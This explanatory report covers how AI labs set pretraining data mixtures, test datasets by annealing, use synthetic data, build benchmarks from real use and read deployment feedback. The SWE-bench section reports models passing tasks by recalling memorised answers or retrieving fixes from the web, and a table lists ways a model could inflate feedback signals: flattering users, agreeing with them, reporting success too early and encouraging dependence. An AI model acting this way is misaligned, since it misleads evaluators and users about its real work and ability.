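Pairwise comparisons can show that a dataset is worth including, but not how much of it to use. The Allen Institute chose the proportion of each dataset for Olmo 3 with a method that *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

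They begin by training a "swarm" of small models, each on a different random mixture of the available domains, such as web pages on health, scientific papers or Python code. Each model yields one row of data: the proportions it trained on, and its score in bits per byte on each of about 50 tasks. Next they fit a formula for every task:

bits per byte = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

The p's are the proportions of the m domains, c is a floor, and each a describes how a domain affects the task. The more negative a is, the more the domain helps. A solver then searches for the proportions that give the lowest average over all tasks.

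Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two domains, web text and code, and that the fits are

code task = 0.40 + exp(−0.2 × web − 2.0 × code)

reading task = 0.70 + exp(−1.5 × web − 0.3 × code)

| Share of code | Code task | Reading task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 57% | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.92 |

The average is lowest at 57% code, but there may not be enough code for that. If the run needs 6 trillion tokens and only 0.45 trillion tokens of code exist, a 57% share would use each file more than seven times. A limit of four uses caps the share at 30%. The Olmo 3 mixture has the same kind of limit, and it uses its code about three times and its mathematical web pages about four and a half times.

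The number of small models needed grows only in proportion to the number of domains. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3 × (m + 1) models for m domains, which is 75 for 24 domains. If each has 30 million weights and is trained on 3 billion tokens, training all 75 takes roughly 7% of the computing needed to train a single model with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The small models can't be much smaller than this. Those with 15 million weights or more ranked mixtures almost as billion-weight models did (a correlation of about 0.89), but the correlation fell to 0.73 for models with one million weights. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes an earlier method, RegMix, which reportedly used 512 models of one million weights for 17 domains. Chen and colleagues looked at RegMix's public code and found that the models had closer to 15 million weights, which may be why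 the method worked.

For Olmo 3's web text, the fitted mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. In a test with billion-weight models, it improved the average across 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte over the natural proportions, though 13 tasks got slightly worse. The formula is an approximation, and Chen and colleagues got better large models when they moved its solution partway back towards the natural proportions. In mid-training, the fitted web proportions gave no improvement, and the Olmo 3 team dropped them.

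Datasets also keep changing while a model is in development. Repeating the whole swarm of small runs after each change would take a lot of compute, so the team freezes the relative proportions of the unchanged data, treats that data as one domain, and refits only the rest. Over five updates, this kept 95% of the benefit of starting again and needed 74% fewer small runs.

The choice of evaluation tasks matters more than any of these refinements, because it in effect determines the choice of data. When the Olmo team replaced its general set of tests with one weighted towards question answering, mathematics or code, the method produced a data mixture that favoured that skill.

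### Adding a dataset near the end of a run

A small, specialised dataset would barely affect benchmark scores in a full pretraining run. Labs therefore test it during annealing, the final phase of the run, when they lower the learning rate to zero and a modest amount of good data can change scores noticeably.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta used this test for Llama 3 in 2024. Meta took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture, while lowering the learning rate to zero. This took less compute than running scaling-law experiments for every small dataset.

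Meta also tried annealing on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and by 6.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain on the flagship model was negligible, which Meta attributed to the larger model already reasoning well enough without such examples. An experiment on a small model can therefore overstate a dataset's value for a large model, which may already have the skills the data teaches.

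The Allen Institute reduced the computation the test requires and added a control. Its standard version trains on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text, and compares the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The control helps separate the effect of the new data from the effect of more training. For mathematics, the team assessed 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five sources. Because the Olmo checkpoints are public, outsiders can run similar tests. *KletterMix* (2026), a paper on a German dataset, compared five runs that started from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint and differed only in the data mixture, using a single machine with eight GPUs.

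A dataset that helps by itself may still hurt in combination, so the Olmo team periodically ran a full mid-training of 100 billion tokens on the best candidates together. It then briefly fine-tuned the result to see whether the gains survived. Over five rounds the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the score after fine-tuning from 35.2 to 37.3. Two deliberately lopsided mixtures show how much the skills compete:

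| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Written answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| No question-answering or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

A model trained on the final mixture scores a few points lower on mathematics and code, but no lower on question answering. The benchmarks can't show whether this is the right compromise, because that depends on what people will use the model for.

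These tests can also mislead for trivial reasons. When the team included chat data with the special markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next, the GSM8K score fell from 49 to zero. The model began printing the markers in its answers, so the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When the team replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46.

### How product use reaches the base model

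So far the evidence of a gap has come from benchmarks. Labs can also use evidence from a product in the same experiments, in three ways, some better documented publicly than others.

The most obvious way to train on product data is to use conversations as training text, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge doing. A California law now requires disclosures similar to the European summaries, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The business news site PYMNTS reports that their filings list user-provided data and synthetic data but identify no specific datasets. Neither these filings nor the European summaries show how much of a base model's corpus consists of chats.

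Disclosure can also lapse between model versions. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the pretraining documentation of 41 open models against 24 criteria. The documentation for Meta's Llama 2 met the criterion for disclosing whether usage data went into training, but the documentation for Llama 3.1 did not. This doesn't show that Meta's practice changed.

Conversations can also influence pretraining without entering the corpus. The Olmo 3 team trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages by how closely they resembled good examples from four sources. One source was WildChat, which *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes as a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. The team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. It also tested base models by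 measuring their loss on the harder tokens in WildChat conversations. Some ChatGPT users' questions from 2023 therefore had a small influence on which web pages another organisation's model learned from in 2025. A company with its own, much larger logs could do the same thing more thoroughly.

The second way is to use real tasks as patterns for synthetic data. A lab could take a request that its model handled badly, remove private details, have another model write a hundred variants with solutions, check the solutions, and train on them. The Olmo team did almost the same thing, starting from a benchmark. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, it generated 100 similar ones, wrote solutions as Python programs, and added discussions of them in English. The resulting 1.1 billion tokens raised the MATH score by 13.2 points in an end-of-run test. The same pipeline would work for user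 requests without any change.

OpenAI's office-work examples and synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra come close to this, but the company's statements don't establish that it modeled the material on users' requests or used it in pretraining.

The third way is to count what people ask for and give the common skills more data, without using anyone's words. In the mixture method, this would mean replacing the plain average over tasks with one weighted by use. In the invented example above, the best share of code was 57% when both tasks counted equally. If only a quarter of requests involved code and the team weighted the tasks accordingly, the best share would fall to about 20%. The Olmo experiments with different test suites show that adjusting the mixture this way works, but the team used benchmarks, not usage counts, to guide it. Weighting by usage is a natural step for a commercial lab, and would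 be very hard to detect from outside.

Usage counts are also biased, because people stop asking for things that a model does badly. If chemists tried a product, got poor answers and left, the counts would show little demand for chemistry, and a lab that relied on them to choose training data would include even less chemistry. Complaints and abandoned tasks would be a better guide here than usage counts (see "Building evaluations from real use").

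### When data chosen for a benchmark helps little else

Data chosen using benchmarks may improve benchmark scores and not much else. The Apple study tested this by deliberately selecting data that resembled benchmark questions. Its researchers took training questions from ten standard benchmarks, ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to those questions, and trained a classifier to predict the ranking for the rest of the web. They then trained models on the top 10%.

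On the ten targeted benchmarks, a model with 7 billion weights trained on the targeted data scored 66.5 on average, against 64.8 for one trained with a strong general-purpose filter. Across a range of smaller runs, the method matched that filter with about half the computing. On 39 other benchmarks, however, the targeted model scored lower, at 44.2 against 46.3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

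Choosing data for a narrower target has worse side effects on other benchmarks. A model trained on data chosen only for LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, scored 26 on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25, while a model trained on data chosen for all ten benchmarks scored 49.

An average score can hide this damage. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied the same selection method to seven benchmarks and tested the models on four others. Scores on three of those were within 2.3 points of those of a model trained on randomly chosen text, but scores on the fourth, LAMBADA, were between 10 and 19 points lower. A team that had not tested on LAMBADA would have seen almost nothing wrong.

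Selecting data for a wider range of benchmarks helps a model on benchmarks that weren't targeted. When Apple's researchers selected data for the 39 other benchmarks, the model did as well on the original ten as one trained on data from the general filter. Performance barely changed with the first five target benchmarks, then rose steadily as the researchers added more. As a further precaution, the Olmo team keeps four benchmarks out of all development decisions so that it can check whether its gains carry over to them.

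Benchmark questions can also get into the training data outright. The Olmo team found entire test sets in widely used public collections. Removing them substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks. But on GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model scored higher with the clean data, probably because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Contamination is worth removing, but it doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

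### Text written by earlier models

Stored conversations include the deployed model's answers, and people publish a lot of model-written text on the web. Both can end up in the next model's training data. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers worried that this would cause model collapse, in which each generation of models is worse than the last because it was trained on the last one's output.

Sampling is the basic reason that models trained on other models' output lose rare material first and accumulate errors. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of every thousand, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn the fact, and neither can any of its successors.

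*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proved that, in a simple statistical model, collapse always follows when each generation trains only on synthetic data. In language-model experiments, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same tendency when each generation's output replaced the original text. But the models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. This held across several model sizes and settings, even though the human share of the data shrinks with each generation. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, the human share falls to a tenth after nine generations.

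Theorists continued to disagree about when synthetic data causes model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *Position* (2025) argues against pessimists that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because "collapse" can mean that a model fails to improve as fast as it would on human text or, much worse, that it becomes useless.

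Labs have largely set aside the original fear of training on synthetic text. About 58% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens came from datasets that its team labels synthetic, and the K2 Team also relied heavily on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) trained a model with 600 million weights on synthetic text alone. On multiple-choice tests, that model beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points. The experiment shows that synthetic text designed for training can work better than human text, but it covers only a single generation, so it doesn't test what happens after ten.

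The collapse experiments trained models on raw model output, whereas labs choose what to generate, then filter and test it before using it. The Olmo team tried five kinds of synthetic text from one public collection and rejected four because they did worse than ordinary web pages. Such tests detect only the problems that the benchmarks cover, so they could miss a gradual loss of rare facts, minor languages or unusual styles, and users might notice it before the lab did.

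## Building evaluations from real use

Benchmarks become less informative as they age. A new one usually separates strong models from weak ones, but after a year or two the best models all score about the same, and some have been trained on the answers. Labs then need new tests, and they increasingly build them from the tasks people use AI products for.

### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate models. It is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the training data. A lab can also tune a model to a test without leaking any answers, as Apple's data-selection experiment showed.

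SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, became saturated and contaminated at the same time. Each task gives the model a bug report from an open-source Python project, and the model's repair has to pass tests that the model can't see. In the six months before February 2026, the record score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those problems. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for repairs that weren't part of the task.

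That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 84%, so the record was already close to the practical limit.

Some models passed faulty tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID.

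OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken too. Models could also look up the solutions. According to Hyrax (2026), a developer site, Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs came from retrieving the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

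If every lab's models have seen the same benchmark answers, their ranking may stay the same even though the gaps between their scores change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, which is large next to the headline estimate of 0.73. A lab can probably tolerate some contamination if it only wants to know which of two models is better, but contamination is a bigger problem if the lab wants to know whether the better model is worth twice the price.

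Tests also go out of date because people start using the products differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By comparison, the typical repair in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified changes fewer than a dozen lines of code.

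### Sorting real requests

A lab has to know what people ask its models to do before it can write tests that match real use. Staff can't read millions of conversations, and users would object if they tried (see "What products record about their users"), so labs use models to sort the conversations.

Anthropic described its system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and groups the summaries whose lists are close. Another model gives each group a title. Clio drops any group that comes from too few people, because a very small group could identify someone. An analyst sees the groups' titles and sizes, such as how many conversations were about debugging websites, without opening the conversations.

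OpenAI started from fixed categories instead. For its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI used models to label a sample of more than a million conversations, and found that about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. To check the labels without reading users' messages, the researchers tested the labelling on WildChat, the public collection of conversations that the Olmo team also used. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests more finely, into 165 activities such as preparing teaching materials and analysing business data.

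Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with another, but a new kind of request can go unnoticed under an old label. Clio's groups can reveal new uses, though they may change each time someone runs the analysis. To find out which requests fail, a lab has to combine either method with data on complaints, repeated attempts or abandoned tasks.

### Turning work into test tasks

To turn a category such as "fixing a bug" into test items, the lab needs three things for each one: a request, the files or facts that go with it, and a standard for judging the result. The lab can take all three from a real piece of work or ask an expert to construct them.

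Cursor builds its internal test, CursorBench, from real work. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool named Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that an engineer gave the AI agent. This pairs what the engineer typed with the code that solved the problem. The engineers are Cursor's own employees, so the company doesn't need to put customers' code in the test.

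The resulting tasks require larger code changes than those in public benchmarks, and the requests are shorter. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. One task is just an error log with the word "fix", according to *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor. Another tests whether the model will challenge a user who blames the wrong part of the program.

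CursorBench also produces wider gaps between models' scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% and Composer 2, which Cursor built from it, scored 73.7%. On CursorBench they scored 36.0% and 61.3%. CursorBench may detect improvements that the public test misses. Composer 2 also had an advantage, since Cursor trained it in the same software environment that CursorBench uses and chose the base model partly by how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Both explanations are probably right to some extent. CursorBench doesn't simply favour its maker's model, because GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 63.9%.

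For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build tasks from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Because they come from jobs rather than ChatGPT logs, they can include work that people have not yet tried to give to an AI system. However, GDPval has only about 30 tasks per occupation, and, as The Decoder points out, a job involves much more than separate tasks with complete instructions.

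Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against choosing tasks by occupation or share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off, such as chip design and finance, so their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Choosing tasks this way may be good for tracking the progress of the most capable models, but for a company whose product has a billion users, it would leave out most of what those users do.

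A third approach is to create conversations for the evaluation. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, produced largely with models and with physicians who tried to provoke mistakes. A group of 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria. Creating the conversations avoids using patients' private messages, but real patients may leave out facts or describe symptoms in ways the test conversations don't cover. Labs can also replay real conversations with a new model before launch, which comes closer to actual use (see "Deciding whether a new version ships").

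### Grading the answers and hiding the questions

Much real work has no single correct answer, so these tests need more elaborate grading. HealthBench gives each conversation its own list of criteria, some worth positive points and some negative, and divides the points an answer earns by the maximum possible. Suppose a conversation has positive criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and a penalty of 8 for naming an unsafe dose. An answer that meets the first two criteria but incurs the penalty gets (10 + 5 − 8)/20, or 35%. A model applies the criteria, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

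For GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Expert time is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automatic grader. It agreed with the experts in 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 71%. That is a good result for the grader, but experts disagree often enough that a lab needs many tasks before it can trust a small difference between two models. Public leaderboards avoid the cost of experts by letting visitors vote, which creates other problems (see "When users prefer a worse answer").

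The last step is to keep the questions out of training data. OpenAI published 220 GDPval tasks and kept the rest private. Cursor keeps CursorBench internal and replaces tasks regularly. Replacing tasks gives scores room to rise again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3 and 52.2% on version 3.1, which added planning, bug-finding and code-review problems. The best score on version 3.1 was 72.9% in July 2026. On version 4.0, the best score was 60.4% in November, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026). To measure progress across versions, Cursor has to run the older models again on the new tasks.

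Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check a test, which matters when the company uses the scores to advertise. Even with a private test, a team that uses the same hundred tasks to choose between dozens of checkpoints will gradually tune its model to them. The Olmo team's precaution of keeping some benchmarks out of all development decisions would help with this too.

### Easy questions, many times over

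Even a good score on realistic tasks doesn't show whether a model gets the same kind of thing right every time, which users notice quickly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built a test for this, starting from embarrassing model failures that people had posted on X and Reddit. They wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

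For each question, the researchers wrote variants with different names, layouts or details, which gave them 315 families of related questions. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original. They then removed 115 of the remaining 251, nearly half, after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, grading problems or faulty variants. The problems with SWE-bench are less surprising given how many flawed families had passed the human test. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and Google keeps 432 of the questions private.

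The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter. It estimates the chance that a model would get 16 tries in a row right, four on each question in a family. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

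A question missed once in six tries scores 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a single miss can cut it from 100% to 33%. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because each model's mistakes cluster on particular questions. About half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

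The stricter score also separates models that look nearly equal. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra when scored on a single try and 29.4 points behind when scored on consistency. A lab can therefore learn more from a nearly saturated test by asking each question several times, though this takes more computing.

Because the researchers chose questions that models had failed, the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Individual people were right 91% of the time on the original questions that stayed in the test, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the full set. No one answered the same question twice, so the models' consistency can't be compared with people's.

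The pattern of mistakes may be more useful to a lab than the totals. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Longer reasoning would therefore probably do little to reduce image-reading errors, and a lab would do better to work on how the model learns from images.

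### Do better scores lead to more use?

If a benchmark represents real work, people should use a model more for the kinds of work where the model's score improves. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, tests this using data on businesses' use of ChatGPT. For each of 19 types of department, such as engineering or sales, it compares GPT-5.6's improvement on the GDPval benchmark with the growth in the share of use that went to frontier models. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

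Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Here that is 0.34², or about 12%, so 88% of the differences between departments had to do with something else. Nineteen departments are also very few. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.34) / (1 − 0.34)) = 0.354

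standard error = 1 / √(19 − 3) = 0.25

The 95% interval for z is 0.354 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −0.136 to 0.844. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship or with none. Excluding zero from the interval would require about 34 departments for a correlation of this size.

The true correlation could be higher than 0.34, because GDPval has few tasks per occupation. With 30 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Noise anywhere near that large in the departments' scores would tend to pull the measured correlation towards zero.

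A correlation between departments also can't explain a change that affected all of them. From April to November 2026, frontier-model requests per active business user grew 3.5 times, while all requests grew 1.4 times. Better models may have caused some of that shift, but new defaults, prices or usage limits could have caused it too. The researchers say benchmarks may be useful for forecasting use but miss some of what drives it.

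More importantly, the study counts requests and doesn't measure whether the work was done well. A lawyer might send more messages because the model drafts good contracts, or because its first drafts need several rounds of correction. Greater use also doesn't show that the work was worth paying for.

Other evidence suggests that capability is becoming a weaker guide to demand. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports an estimate for several leading labs that a 10-point rise in model intelligence goes with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. This is again only an association. The link may have weakened because cheaper models have become good enough for many jobs, which would make developers care more about price.

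### Cost per successful task

One way to combine quality and price is to ask what each successful piece of work costs. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, recommends this in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026). The calculation is

cost per successful task = total cost of all tasks / number of tasks that met the quality standard

The total cost should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking and correcting the results. Cursor publishes the average model cost per task next to each CursorBench score, so readers can see how much these other costs matter. The table uses CursorBench 3.1 figures from July 2026 and treats the score as the share of tasks that succeeded. "Medium" and "Max" are settings for how much the model reasons. The last column adds an invented cost of $100 in engineers' time for every failure.

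| Model | Score | Model cost per task | Cost per success | With $100 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | $0.87 | $59 |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 | $6.80 | $62 |
| Fable 5 Medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | $11.85 | $55 |
| Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | $18.02 | $24.72 | $62 |

Composer 2.5 is far cheaper to run than the others. When failures are expensive, Fable 5 Medium has the lowest total cost, even though it costs 15 times as much to run as Composer 2.5. The two break even when a failure costs about $73. Fable 5 Max has a higher total cost than Medium at every failure cost in this range, because its three extra points of accuracy don't save enough to offset a price more than twice as high. The right choice depends on how much a mistake costs the customer, which no benchmark measures.

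That makes the measure more useful to a product team than a score or a token price alone. But OpenAI sells expensive models, and the measure helps it argue that customers shouldn't just choose the cheapest tokens. Friar's example is a coding test on which GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 at a lower estimated cost. The result can also depend on who sets the quality standard. A seller that counts every finished task as a success will report a lower cost than a customer who counts only work that needed no correction.

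Friar writes that each new generation of models should make completed tasks cheaper. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling over the period for which data existed, because newer reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

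## What products record about their users

To calculate the cost per successful task, a lab has to know which tasks succeeded, and often only the customer knows that. Labs therefore look for clues in deployment signals, which are measurements of how people use a released product. Some of these are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button. The rest are implicit feedback, which the lab infers from behaviour, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit.

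### What each signal can show

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down arrives within seconds and applies to one answer, but it usually comes without a reason. A thumbs-down on a contract summary may mean it was wrong, too long or in the wrong tone. Ratings are also limited by what users are able to judge. Someone who asks about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer may well approve of a wrong answer that sounds confident.

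A product can also show a user two answers to the same request and have them pick the better one. Since the same person judges both, it doesn't matter that some people are harder to please than others. But the choice shows only which answer the person preferred. Both may be wrong, and a hurried reader may just pick the longer or tidier one.

Users often request a new answer because the first one was poor, but they may also want several options, such as ten slogans. The user's next message can be more informative because it may identify the mistake, as in "no, I meant the 2024 figures." To use such complaints, the lab needs a model that can distinguish them from ordinary follow-up questions, and it will still miss users who gave up without writing anything.

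If the product changes files, the lab can check whether the user accepted an edit and whether it is still there a day later. These reactions reflect the value of the work more closely than the user's opinion of it does, and Cursor uses them as rewards (see "Retraining a live coding model every few hours"). Still, people keep bad code that they haven't tested and delete good code when their plans change. Task completion is a good measure when something outside the model confirms the result, such as a new calendar entry. An AI agent's own report that it has finished is very weak evidence by itself.

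Return visits reflect how useful someone finds the product as a whole, but they also depend on prices, holidays and rival products. Someone whose problem is only half solved may also have more reason to come back tomorrow than someone whose problem is solved. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company deletes saved chats after 18 months by default but keeps less specific information, about how often people use Gemini, until they delete their accounts.

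Labs also learn from their own staff, who can try a model before its release and explain in detail what went wrong. But many staff members know how language models work, and they may unknowingly avoid the kinds of request that would go wrong for a newcomer.

The table compares the signals. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | Volume | Delay | Main source of noise | How a model could raise it without doing better work |
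|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Low | Seconds | Few people rate | Flatter the user |
| Side-by-side choices | Low | Seconds | Careless choices | Write longer, tidier answers |
| Regenerated answers | Medium | Seconds to minutes | Some users want variety | Sound more certain |
| Complaints in the next message | Medium | Minutes | Many unhappy users stay silent | Agree with the user |
| Edits kept or reverted | High in coding tools | Minutes to days | Untested code, changed plans | Make only small, safe edits |
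| Task completion | High for agents | Minutes to hours | Unclear definition of "done" | Report success too early |
| Return visits | High | Days to months | Price, habit, rivals | Encourage dependence |
| Staff use | Very low | Hours | Unusual users | Suit the tastes of engineers |

The last column matters most when a lab trains on a signal instead of just monitoring it, because training favours whatever raises the signal (see "When users prefer a worse answer").

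### Why ratings misstate satisfaction

People who leave ratings differ from people who don't. If a hypothetical product has 10,000 users, 90% of them satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, then only 75% of the people who leave ratings are satisfied.

| | Users | Share who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 9,000 | 1% | 90 positive |
| Dissatisfied | 1,000 | 3% | 30 negative |

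Only 90 of the 120 ratings, or 75%, are positive. With ten million users, the lab would have a thousand times as many ratings, and 75% would still be positive. More data reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

The size of the distortion follows from a simple relation:

positive ratings / negative ratings = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (rating rate of the satisfied / rating rate of the dissatisfied)

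Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, but satisfied users are a third as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones. The product then records 9 × 1/3 = 3 positive ratings for every negative one. A lab that knew both groups' rating rates could recover the true 90%, but it doesn't know them because it can't see whether the people who left no rating were satisfied. It can estimate satisfaction by asking a random sample of users, although those who dismiss the question may differ from those who answer it.

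If the bias stayed constant, the lab could still use ratings to compare two versions of a model. But a new version can change who leaves a rating. Suppose it satisfies 92% of users instead of 90%, but its failures are more annoying, so 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating instead of 3%. The lab now gets 92 positive and 40 negative ratings. The positive share falls from 75% to 70%, even though more people are satisfied. Redesigning the rating button could cause a similar shift without any change to the model.

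Rare ratings also make small improvements hard to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of ratings that each version needs is roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the positive share and d is the difference that the lab wants to detect. With p at 0.75 and d at one percentage point, that is 30,000 ratings. If 1.2% of users leave one, as in the first example, each version needs 2.5 million users. The largest chatbots can easily manage that for all requests together, but probably not for questions about Portuguese tax law. A signal that the product records for every user would need only about 30,000 users at a similar success rate, which is one reason why implicit feedback is attractive despite its ambiguity.

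### People who read the conversations

Labs can avoid some of these problems by paying people to judge real conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise its replies. The report draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts. According to the documents, contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

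Reviewers can correct for some of the weaknesses of users' ratings. The lab chooses which conversations they read, so it can include those that nobody rated. It can also give them written standards that penalize flattery, even when the user loved the answer. But reviewers usually can't know whether the advice worked or the code ran. They also read only a small fraction of all conversations. In a hypothetical example, 500 reviewers who each read 50 conversations a day would cover 25,000 a day, while hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT.

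Google says reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A suggested answer is more useful for training than a thumbs-down because it gives the model a better answer to learn from. Meta says it also uses trained reviewers, for example on voice recordings from its Quest headsets if a user's settings allow Meta to store them for product improvement.

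The main objection to having people review conversations is that users tell chatbots things they would not tell a stranger. Cox points out that many use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend. Someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably have no idea a contractor might be analysing their conversations. OpenAI replied that reviewers don't see usernames and that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

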